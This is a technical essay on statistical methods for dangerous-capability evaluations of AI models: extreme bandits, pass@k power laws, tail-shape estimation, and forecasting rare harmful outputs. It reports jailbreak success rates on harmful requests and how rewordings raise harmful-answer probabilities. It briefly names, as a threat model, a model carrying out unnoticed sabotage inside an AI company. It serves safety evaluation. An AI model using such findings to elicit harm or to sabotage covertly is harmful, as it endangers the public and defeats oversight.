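Configuration B is an arm that MaxUCB handles badly. Its L is only about 0.07, far below the values in the hyperparameter data. With c = 0.5 and 100 runs to divide between A and B, MaxUCB gives B just four runs unless one of them scores 0.9, which happens 19% of the time. With 1,000 runs, it gives B six, and the chance rises to only 26%. Splitting 100 runs equally would give a 92% chance of finding the 0.9.

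## Does a dangerous capability evaluation need the best run or the best configuration?

An extreme bandit algorithm searches for a single excellent run. Many safety questions are about a configuration, such as how often it breaks into a network or whether someone with only one attempt could rely on it. Whether an evaluator needs the best run or the best configuration depends on who might misuse the model and how many attempts they would get.

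### Three targets and their formulas

X_k is the score of one run of configuration k, u is the lowest score that counts as a success, and p_k is the probability that one run of configuration k reaches u. The person misusing the model has m attempts, which may be more or fewer than the evaluator's n runs.

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| The best single run | $\mathbb{E}[\max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,t}]$, over all ways of choosing the n runs |
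| The configuration with the highest average | $\mathbb{E}[X_k]$, over all configurations k |
| The configuration most likely to succeed at least once | $1-(1-p_k)^m$, over all configurations k |

Extreme bandit algorithms look for the highest-scoring single run, whereas best-arm identification looks for the arm with the highest average score. A best-arm algorithm explores for a while and then names one arm. Only the quality of that arm counts, so low scores during exploration don't matter. Some versions fix the number of pulls and minimise the chance of naming the wrong arm, while others fix that chance and minimise the number of pulls.

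Finding a success can take far fewer runs than finding the best configuration. If two configurations succeed in 20% and 30% of runs, ten runs of each produce at least one success 99.7% of the time. But the better configuration has more successes only about 70% of the time, counting each tie as half. Raising that to 95% takes about 100 runs of each.

For scores between 0 and 1, one formula connects all three targets:

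$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } m \text{ runs of } k] = \int_0^1 \Big[1-\big(1-\Pr(X_k \ge u)\big)^m\Big]\,du.$$

The expected best score is the chance of at least one success, averaged over every threshold u. With m = 1, it is the ordinary average score. An evaluator who knows the score at which real harm begins can ignore the other thresholds, and this can change which configuration they choose.

In the first section's example, configuration A scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while B scores 0.9 once in twenty runs and 0.2 otherwise. A has the higher expected best score for up to 16 runs. But once the threshold for harm is fixed, the number of runs no longer affects which configuration is best. If harm begins at 0.8, B is better even for a single run, because A never scores that high. If harm begins at 0.5, A is better because it succeeds every time, while B succeeds only one time in twenty.

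### Matching the target to the threat

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes threat modelling as working out how particular actors could use AI to cause harm and designing evaluations around the capabilities they would need. An evaluator choosing among the three targets has to know how many attempts the actor gets and whether the actor can recognise a success.

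An actor who can retry freely and recognise success needs only one good run. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone developing an attack on a widely used program can retry this way, because they can test each version on their own copy and a failure costs only money. An evaluation of this threat should therefore look for the model's best run, since a low average does not show that the model is safe.

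Retrying against a live system is harder, since a failed attack may alert the defenders. If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the attack for good, the same model's overall chance of success falls from 87% to 29%.

Recognising success can also be difficult. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, let a model answer each question several times. They measure coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and accuracy, the share for which the answer finally chosen is correct. Their reported gains imply that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, reached about 60% coverage on 500 mathematics questions with 16 attempts at each. Accuracy was only about 34% when a second model scored the answers and chose the most promising one. A novice with 16 versions of a laboratory procedure could also struggle to tell which, if any, would work, and checking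 each one might take weeks.

An actor with one chance succeeds with probability p_k. Sabotage by a model inside an AI company is close to this case, because a model caught in the act is unlikely to get another 99 attempts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the evidence that a developer might offer against this risk, including assessments showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed.

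An actor who needs reliability depends on a model's average performance. A criminal group that attacks thousands of companies earns roughly in proportion to the number of successes, as in an ordinary bandit problem. Similarly, one way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to be able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a 2% success rate means paying for an average of fifty runs per success. A plan whose steps must all work requires even greater reliability.

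| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 | Success in a single attempt | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 2% | practically 0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 95% | 60% |

Some official risk thresholds also require evidence that a single run, however impressive, would not provide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consistency in operations among its examples for the middle tier of cyber risk. One of the two ways to reach the highest tier is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

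### Why one pass-or-fail task has one best configuration

On a single pass-or-fail task, the configuration with the highest success rate is best under all three targets, because 1 − (1 − p)^m rises with p for any number of attempts m. If the success rates are known, mixing configurations can't do better. If configuration k gets N_k runs, the chance that every run fails is the product of the terms (1 − p_k)^{N_k}, and moving a run to the configuration with the highest p_k never increases this product. Switching in response to results doesn't help either, because every result before the first success is a failure. Mixing can help only with graded scores, as in the first section's example with two arms and two pulls.

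On this kind of task, the extreme objective changes only how the evaluator explores and when they stop. Before the first success, the evaluator knows only how often each configuration has failed. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the configuration's next run will succeed, or at best leaves it unchanged. If results from one configuration carry no information about the others, the best plan is to always run the configuration most likely to succeed next. The chance that every run fails is the product of each run's chance of failure. Since no configuration's prospects improve after a failure, this plan makes that product as small as possible for any budget.

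For example, suppose an evaluator knows that configuration D succeeds in 3% of runs and thinks C's success rate is equally likely to be 10% or zero. C's first run has a 5% chance of success, so the evaluator starts there. After nine failures, the chance for C's next run has fallen to 2.8%, and the evaluator switches to D for good. If the evaluator has the same beliefs about every configuration, the rule takes them in turn, which divides the runs equally. Nishihara and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat this equal division in general.

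The extreme objective gives no reason to continue after the first success, but stopping there makes the success rate hard to estimate. Dividing one by the number of runs up to and including the first success gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the true rate is 2%, the estimate averages 8%. Continuing to a second success and dividing one by the number of runs before that second success removes the bias, though the estimate is still very noisy.

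Choosing the configuration with the best results also biases the estimate of its success rate upward. If twenty configurations all have a true success rate of 20% and the evaluator runs each ten times, the highest observed rate will average about 45%. An evaluator concerned about an actor who has only one chance or needs reliability should therefore run the chosen configuration again and count only the new runs.

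### Several tasks, several scaffolds

When a benchmark pools many tasks, the configuration with the highest average score may not be the best one for repeated attempts. Suppose configuration E always solves the same 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others, while F solves each task in 10% of its runs. E has the higher average score, 40% against 10%. But F solves an average of 41 tasks with five attempts per task and 88 with twenty, while E still solves 40.

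An evaluator can also use different scaffolds for different tasks. With T tasks, let p_{ik} be the chance that one run of configuration k solves task i, and N_{ik} the number of such runs. The expected share of tasks solved at least once is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_{ik})^{N_{ik}}\right].$$

A configuration with a mediocre average can contribute a lot to this sum if it solves tasks that the others never do.

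*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on SWE-bench Lite. This benchmark has 300 real problems that users reported in open-source software, and the agent has to write a code change that passes the project's tests. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together, the five solved 184. An evaluator who used only the best scaffold would have missed 37 problems that the model could solve, or 20% of the combined total.

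The same problems were mostly easy or hard for all five scaffolds. All five solved 52 of the same problems. If their successes had been independent of one another, that number would have been only about three, and the five would have solved about 275 problems between them. Hao and colleagues instead treat 52 as a small overlap and take it as a sign that each scaffold leads the model towards different problems.

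The comparison also does not show whether the extra 37 came from different scaffolds or from more attempts, because Hao and colleagues did not compare the combined total with repeated runs of one scaffold. If each of the 153 problems that the best scaffold failed on had a 7% chance of success on a fresh run, four more runs would have solved about 38 of them. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to give the best scaffold five runs per problem and compare its total with 184.

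Sometimes a scaffold fails for a trivial reason. Hao and colleagues describe agents that saved their finished work in a way that gave the grading program an empty submission. Reminding an agent to check the submission first can raise its pass rate by more than 2%. Their system, ReCreate, looks for such faults in the records of past runs and revises the scaffold. It aims to find the single scaffold with the highest expected score across a field's tasks, which suits a company that wants to offer one agent. An evaluator can instead use several scaffolds and count a task as solved if any of them solves it.

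### Dividing attempts among tasks

Zuo and Zhu treat the division of attempts among questions as a bandit problem. They use a single configuration, and each question is an arm. An extreme bandit needs one excellent result from any arm, whereas they want at least one good result from as many arms as possible. If N_i is the number of attempts at question i and n the total budget, the aim is to maximise

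$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\text{best score on question } i \ge u\Big\} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{T} N_i \le n.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Best-arm identification would not help here because it finds the questions with the highest average scores, which are the easy ones.

Their basic algorithm gives every unsolved question one more attempt, removes the questions that now have a good enough answer, and repeats until the budget runs out. They compare it with an equal division that ignores earlier successes. Let p_i be the chance that one attempt at question i succeeds, and suppose that the grader never makes a mistake. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of attempts needed to solve every question with high probability is

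$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{p_i} \quad \text{for their algorithm, and at least} \quad \frac{T}{\min_i p_i} \quad \text{for equal division.}$$

Equal division has to give every task as many attempts as the hardest one needs. If a suite has 60 tasks with a 50% success rate and ten with a 2% success rate, Zuo and Zhu's algorithm would solve all 70 in 620 runs on average, and in fewer than 1,000 at least 95% of the time. Equal division would need about 262 runs per task, or 18,340 in total, for a 95% chance of solving them all. At $10 a run, Zuo and Zhu's algorithm would cost about $6,200 on average, and equal division about $183,000.

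A method with a separate exploration phase falls in between. Zuo and Zhu prove that if the method first gives every task a fixed number of attempts, it wastes most of them on the easy tasks, which need only one or two.

The largest saving in their experiments was about fourfold. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B an average of eight attempts per question on 479 LiveCodeBench code-execution questions. Their algorithm raised coverage from about 81% to 91%, and dividing attempts equally among the questions required four times as many attempts to match it. The algorithm received immediate feedback on whether each answer was correct, as would an actor who can recognise success.

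The basic algorithm does badly when many questions are impossible, because it never removes them and they use up more and more of the budget. Zuo and Zhu tested this on mathematics questions that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had failed to answer in 16 attempts. Another of their rules, which favours questions on which the model's answers vary a lot between attempts, worked much better on these questions. The model's answers to questions it could not solve even in 500 attempts were often incomplete or badly formatted, and so varied less.

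That rule could mislead an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities. A scaffold can cause badly formatted answers, like the empty submissions that Hao and colleagues found, and the model might solve the task with a different scaffold. It would be safer to remove each task once a run solves it and try other configurations on the rest.

### What safety frameworks ask elicitation to match

AI companies' safety frameworks generally define the goal of elicitation by what an adversary could achieve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. Evaluators should therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators might also need to fine-tune the model, since an adversary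 could. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, repeats this point. It adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under such a rule, failed searches matter as well as successful ones.

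For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it considers a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. The team can make many more attempts and is better able to judge the results, and these are the two differences that affect the choice of target. The policy's main sections require regular risk reports that include capability evaluations, but don't specify how to elicit the capabilities.

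The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for elicitation that matches both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives examples of what evaluators can adjust, including computing power per task, rate limits, tools and fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses elicitation experiments to model threat actors, and its checklist for its own evaluators includes fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that could help.

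None of these companies specifies a number of attempts in its passages on elicitation, and practice varies widely. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI reported success within 12 attempts on hacking exercises, while Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber evaluations. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. For machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, with each set totaling about 32 hours. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

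Vague wording makes such commitments hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They concluded that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

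An evaluator could estimate the number of attempts from the attacker's budget. At $10 a run, an attacker with $1 million could pay for 100,000 runs. If one run in 10,000 succeeds, that attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once, while an evaluator with 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing a success.

With graded scores, the adversary's budget also affects which configuration the evaluator should study. An evaluator limited to ten runs might get a higher expected best score from configuration A, while an attacker with 100 runs would do better with B. Extreme bandit algorithms maximise the best score within the evaluator's own budget, so even a perfect one could lead the evaluator to study A instead of B.

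## Are AI success rates heavy-tailed, and what does that do to the guarantees?

Researchers often call language models' results heavy-tailed, but they use the term for at least four different quantities. A heavy-tailed result may therefore not favor algorithms that look for heavy tails, such as ExtremeHunter, whose guarantee concerns only the raw score of a run.

| Quantity | Varies across | What a heavy tail means |
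|---|---|---|
| Raw score | runs of one configuration | now and then, a score far above all the others |
| Success probability p, near zero | tasks | many tasks on which the model almost never succeeds |
| Attempts before the first success | tasks | a few tasks with enormously long waits |
| Largest success probability | sets of prompts | a rare prompt that works far more often than the rest |

A score with a ceiling can't meet ExtremeHunter's second-order Pareto condition, which requires the chance of exceeding x to differ from Cx^{−α} by an error that shrinks faster than Cx^{−α} as x grows. Above the ceiling that chance is zero, so the error equals Cx^{−α}. This rules out every score between 0 and 1, including success probabilities.

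An evaluator can make a bounded score heavy-tailed by changing the scale, but the result means less than it seems to. If a score X is uniform between 0 and 1, then 1/(1 − X) has an exact Pareto distribution with tail index 1. The best run is the same on both scales, but regret is now a difference on the new scale, where raising X from 0.99 to 0.999 counts ten times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. A configuration that never scores above 0.6 is still bounded on the new scale, at 2.5.

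### Why failures fall slowly across a benchmark

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But the share of a benchmark's tasks that remain unsolved often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law in k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how p varies among tasks.

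Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if f(p) behaves like Cp^{b−1} near zero, for some positive C and b, then for large k

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

(This b is unrelated to the b in ExtremeHunter.) They also prove the converse, that under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must behave like p^{b−1} if failures fall like k^{−b}. Their theorems concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure share once the model has solved most of the tasks.

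*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has a short derivation of the forward direction. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^{−kp}, so only small values of p contribute to the average. Substituting z = kp gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-z} z^{b-1}\,dz \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

After k attempts, the model has probably solved every task with p well above 1/k. The remaining tasks mostly have p around 1/k or lower, and the density of p near zero determines how many there are.

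Suppose the share of tasks with a success probability below p is √p. Then half the tasks have p below 25%, a tenth have p below 1%, and one in a hundred has p below 0.01%. The density is 0.5p^{−1/2}, so b = 0.5. After 10 attempts, 27% of tasks remain unsolved, falling to 8.8% after 100, 2.8% after 1,000 and 0.9% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

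*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a case in which failures fall faster than any power of k, so not every benchmark has a power law. In this case, the density of success rates p vanishes near zero at least as fast as exp(−c/p^γ) for some positive c and γ, which leaves too few nearly impossible tasks to slow the decline to a power law.

### From small probabilities to long waits

A task with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average before the first success. If the density of p behaves like Cp^{b−1} near zero, then for large x

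$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{1}{p} > x\right) = \Pr\!\left(p < \frac{1}{x}\right) \approx \int_0^{1/x} C p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,x^{-b}.$$

If the density of success rates p across tasks is approximately Cp^{b−1} near zero, the number of attempts until the first success has a Pareto tail with tail index b. A task with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. Averaging 1/p across tasks includes the integral of Cp^{b−2} near zero, which is infinite when b is at most 1. The mean waiting time across tasks is then infinite, even though each task's own mean is finite.

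A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so if none is impossible, its average waiting time is finite. But a few of the hardest tasks determine that average, and it keeps growing as tasks are added. In the example with b = 0.5, the median task takes 4 attempts on average. Among 100 such tasks, the hardest typically takes about 21,000 attempts, and all 100 together take about 35,000. Doubling the number of tasks quadruples the total.

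The curves that researchers fit to benchmarks lead to the same conclusion. They usually have the form −log(pass@k) = ak^{−b}, which means that a random task needs at most k attempts with probability exp(−ak^{−b}). This is a Fréchet distribution with tail index b, the limit for the maximum of heavy-tailed scores. Equivalently, *DecompRL* (2026) says that the log of the number of attempts needed has a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/b. It suggests imagining that each problem is difficult in several separate ways, and that the worst of these determines how many attempts the model needs.

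### How large is b?

Schaeffer and colleagues used two existing sets of results with up to 10,000 attempts per task. In one, seven small Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers tried to get past the safety training of seven chat models with 159 harmful requests. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for the mathematics problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the harmful requests. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest exponents in each set and the success rates calculated from their fitted curves.

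| Model | Tasks | b | Success in 1 attempt | Success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | mathematics | 0.19 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia 12B | mathematics | 0.37 | 1.6% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | harmful requests | 0.26 | 0.2% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | harmful requests | 0.49 | 2.6% | 96% |

Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the limit, so it had no cluster of nearly impossible tasks, and its failures fell faster than a power law.

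All the fitted exponents are below 1, so the mean waiting time would be infinite if the power laws continued to p = 0, but the data can't establish that they do. The theorem describes the limit as k grows, and Pythia 70M still fails on most problems after 10,000 attempts, so its exponent describes the middle of the curve. With 128 problems, the failure share can't be measured more finely than one problem, or 0.8%. If even one problem is impossible, the curve eventually flattens.

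The attempts on the harmful requests weren't fully independent either, because the researchers made them in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this to have only a minor effect, but they suspect it is why their two ways of estimating b agreed less well on these data.

It is also unclear whether the power law comes from the models or from the benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. An evaluator who writes ten hacking exercises of similar difficulty has no particular reason to expect a power law among them. And b describes one configuration's performance across tasks, while a bandit algorithm has to find out how configurations differ on a single task.

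### Forecasting many attempts from a few

If the distribution of p has a simple shape, an evaluator can estimate it from a small number of attempts and calculate the success rate for a much larger number. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. With parameters b and d, its density is proportional to p^{b−1}(1 − p)^{d−1}, so it always has a power law near zero. The number of successes in N attempts at a task then has a beta-binomial distribution:

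$$\Pr(s \text{ successes}) = \binom{N}{s}\frac{B(b+s,\;d+N-s)}{B(b,d)}, \qquad 1-\text{pass@}k = \frac{B(b,\;d+k)}{B(b,d)},$$

where B is the beta function. They choose the b and d that make the observed counts most likely, then use the formula on the right to forecast.

The usual method is to draw a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at values of k too large for the evaluator to observe. In their tests, extending the line sometimes gave predicted success rates above 100%.

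Kazdan and colleagues also criticise the method in an earlier paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which several of them co-wrote. The method sorts the estimated success rates into bins and fits a distribution to the bins. They found that this puts too much weight near zero and makes the forecasts for large k too low.

Their other improvement is to give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This limits the number of attempts on easy tasks, which provide almost no information about the density near zero.

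In one simulation, each method used 256 attempts on 64 tasks to estimate the success rate after 1,000 attempts per task. With equal sampling, the root-mean-square error was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 points for the beta-binomial method. Giving the attempts to the hardest tasks reduced the beta-binomial method's error to 0.2 points. But the true success rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial method had exactly the right model.

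The tests on real data used programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per task to check the forecasts against. The new method's forecasts, made from only 10,000 attempts across all tasks, or about 80 per task, followed the true curves much more closely than the other methods' forecasts. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs, so its typical error was less than a third as large.

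The forecasts assume that every attempt at a task starts fresh with the same probability of success, so they don't apply to agents that learn from their failures or attackers who adapt their prompts. The beta distribution also assumes that no task is impossible. If half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0, the success rate never rises above 50%, but a fitted beta distribution gives the impossible tasks a small chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues show that the forecast for this case is too high when every task gets the same number of attempts and the sampling budget is small. They also tested a version with a separate group of tasks at p = 0. Their data can't distinguish an impossible task from one with a success probability well below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for far more than 10,000 attempts.

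### The largest success probability among many prompts

A company whose model answers millions of requests worries instead that one will be worded in a way that reliably brings out a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among many thousands.

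Because probabilities stop at 1, they first convert each one to a score with no ceiling:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes a score ψ of −3.1, 0.01 becomes −1.5, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The researchers then assume that the largest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, which has a light tail. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above y is close to a straight line, v − κy, for large y. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to higher scores.

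If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the straight line means that

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-1/\kappa}$$

for some constant A. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the method multiplies it by two thirds for each further factor of ten. The forecast is about 0.002 for one query in 10,000 and 0.017 for one in 100,000.

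Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, without proving it. In training, a model's average error falls as a power of the compute used, and they treat additional queries as a kind of additional optimisation.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer. They forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for four Claude models, two of them without safety training. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence rather than of every harmful answer.

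| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (powers of ten) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten when the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

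A smaller test, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, was closer to what an evaluator would want to know. It sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to make a choice much like one a bandit algorithm makes. After seeing 100 to 1,000 queries from each of two models, they had to decide which model should get the whole budget. One wrote better queries, and the other could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts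 were right 79% of the time.

None of these tests went beyond 1,000 times the sample size. They also always took the later queries from the same source as the sample, so they don't cover an attacker who changes tactics after each failure.

### Measuring probabilities that are too small to see

To use such forecasts, an evaluator has to measure probabilities that may be one in a thousand or lower. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how common small probabilities are. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted how many produced at least one harmful answer.

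| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and even a very accurate judge will make mistakes over 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from the judge's errors.

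Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, an old technique for rare events, to estimate the same probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary sampling needed. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

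The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, a rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. For an evaluator, each wording is part of a different configuration, so the estimated probabilities for two configurations that look equivalent can differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

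They also forecast the largest probability among unseen requests, and report that these forecasts were accurate. Their test was easier than Jones and colleagues'. It used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the other 70%, so the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the sample. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both sets.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of an extreme result without using the model's weights. The method draws random prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the ones with the most extreme results, makes small changes to those, and repeats with a higher threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each threshold estimates the probability of the final event. If a tenth pass each of three thresholds and 30% of the last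 group reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

One study used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The results varied considerably with the distribution of prompts. The procedure doesn't ensure that the prompts resemble what people actually write, and the study warns against reading the estimates as rates in real use. The tail depends on the model, the prompts and the measure of severity.

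### How reliable are estimates of tail shape?

Angell et al. and Eshra et al. estimate how much probability lies in a tail. ExtremeHunter also has to estimate the tail's shape, which is harder. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether tail shape can distinguish language models that have similar averages and similarly bad worst results. Zhou scored four open models' completions of 30,000 prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 1. He measured shape by ξ, which equals 1/α for a heavy tail and 0 for an exponential one, and found three ways to get a false result.

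With only 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The tail model had passed a standard test of fit on the small sample, so passing that test does not show that the estimate is accurate.

The ceiling of 1 on scores caused a larger error. On the original scale, the four models had estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which correspond to tail indices between about 0.8 and 1.1. The highest estimate, for Mistral-Nemo, would imply an infinite expected score, even though no score can exceed 1. Most completions scored close to 0 and a few scored close to 1, which can make a formula that assumes no ceiling indicate a heavy tail. When Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling, and looked at the top 1% of completions, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, so the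 tails were light.

The choice of threshold could also produce a false result. Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds. At one threshold, two models differed clearly, by 0.14, but the difference disappeared at a slightly different threshold.

For tails that are close to exponential, Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each. If the threshold is the top 5%, that means more than 31,000 runs of each model. Heavier tails require more runs. By the same formula, distinguishing a tail index of 2 from 2.5 takes about 66,000 runs of each configuration, which would cost $660,000 per configuration at $10 a run.

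These results come from one set of prompts, four models and two ways of scoring. Only one pair of models was similar enough for the main comparison, and their difference in tail shape was 0.095, just below the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the minimum for a useful difference. The study therefore found no useful difference but can't rule one out. Zhou also hasn't yet shown on real data that the procedure would detect a genuine difference.

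Jones and colleagues partly avoid these problems in their forecasts. They remove the ceiling before fitting, as Zhou recommends, and near p = 1 the two conversions are almost the same. They also assume a Gumbel shape instead of estimating it. But they still estimate the slope of the line from ten scores, with a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In the example where one query in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, an error of that size would put the forecast for one in 100,000 anywhere from 0.005 to 0.04.

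### Which guarantees survive?

For raw scores, the evidence doesn't support ExtremeHunter or ExtremeETC. Most evaluation scores have a ceiling, and Zhou found light tails even after removing it. The regret bounds for the QoMax algorithms allow light tails but cover only scores without a ceiling. A measure such as answer length comes closer to what these theorems require, at least until it reaches the model's output limit. The guarantees for Max-CB and MaxUCB depend on how often a configuration scores near its maximum, not on heavy tails.

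Those two guarantees weaken when many success probabilities are close to zero. On a pass-or-fail task, Max-CB's user has to specify a success rate that every configuration capable of succeeding will reach. Under a power law, no positive rate holds for all tasks. In the example where a share √p of tasks have a success probability below p, assuming a rate of at least 5% would be wrong for 22% of tasks, and at least 1% would be wrong for 10%. Other configurations might do better on those tasks, which would make the wrong assumption matter less. Where none does, the evaluator is in the situation behind the impossibility theorem, and equal division is hard to beat.

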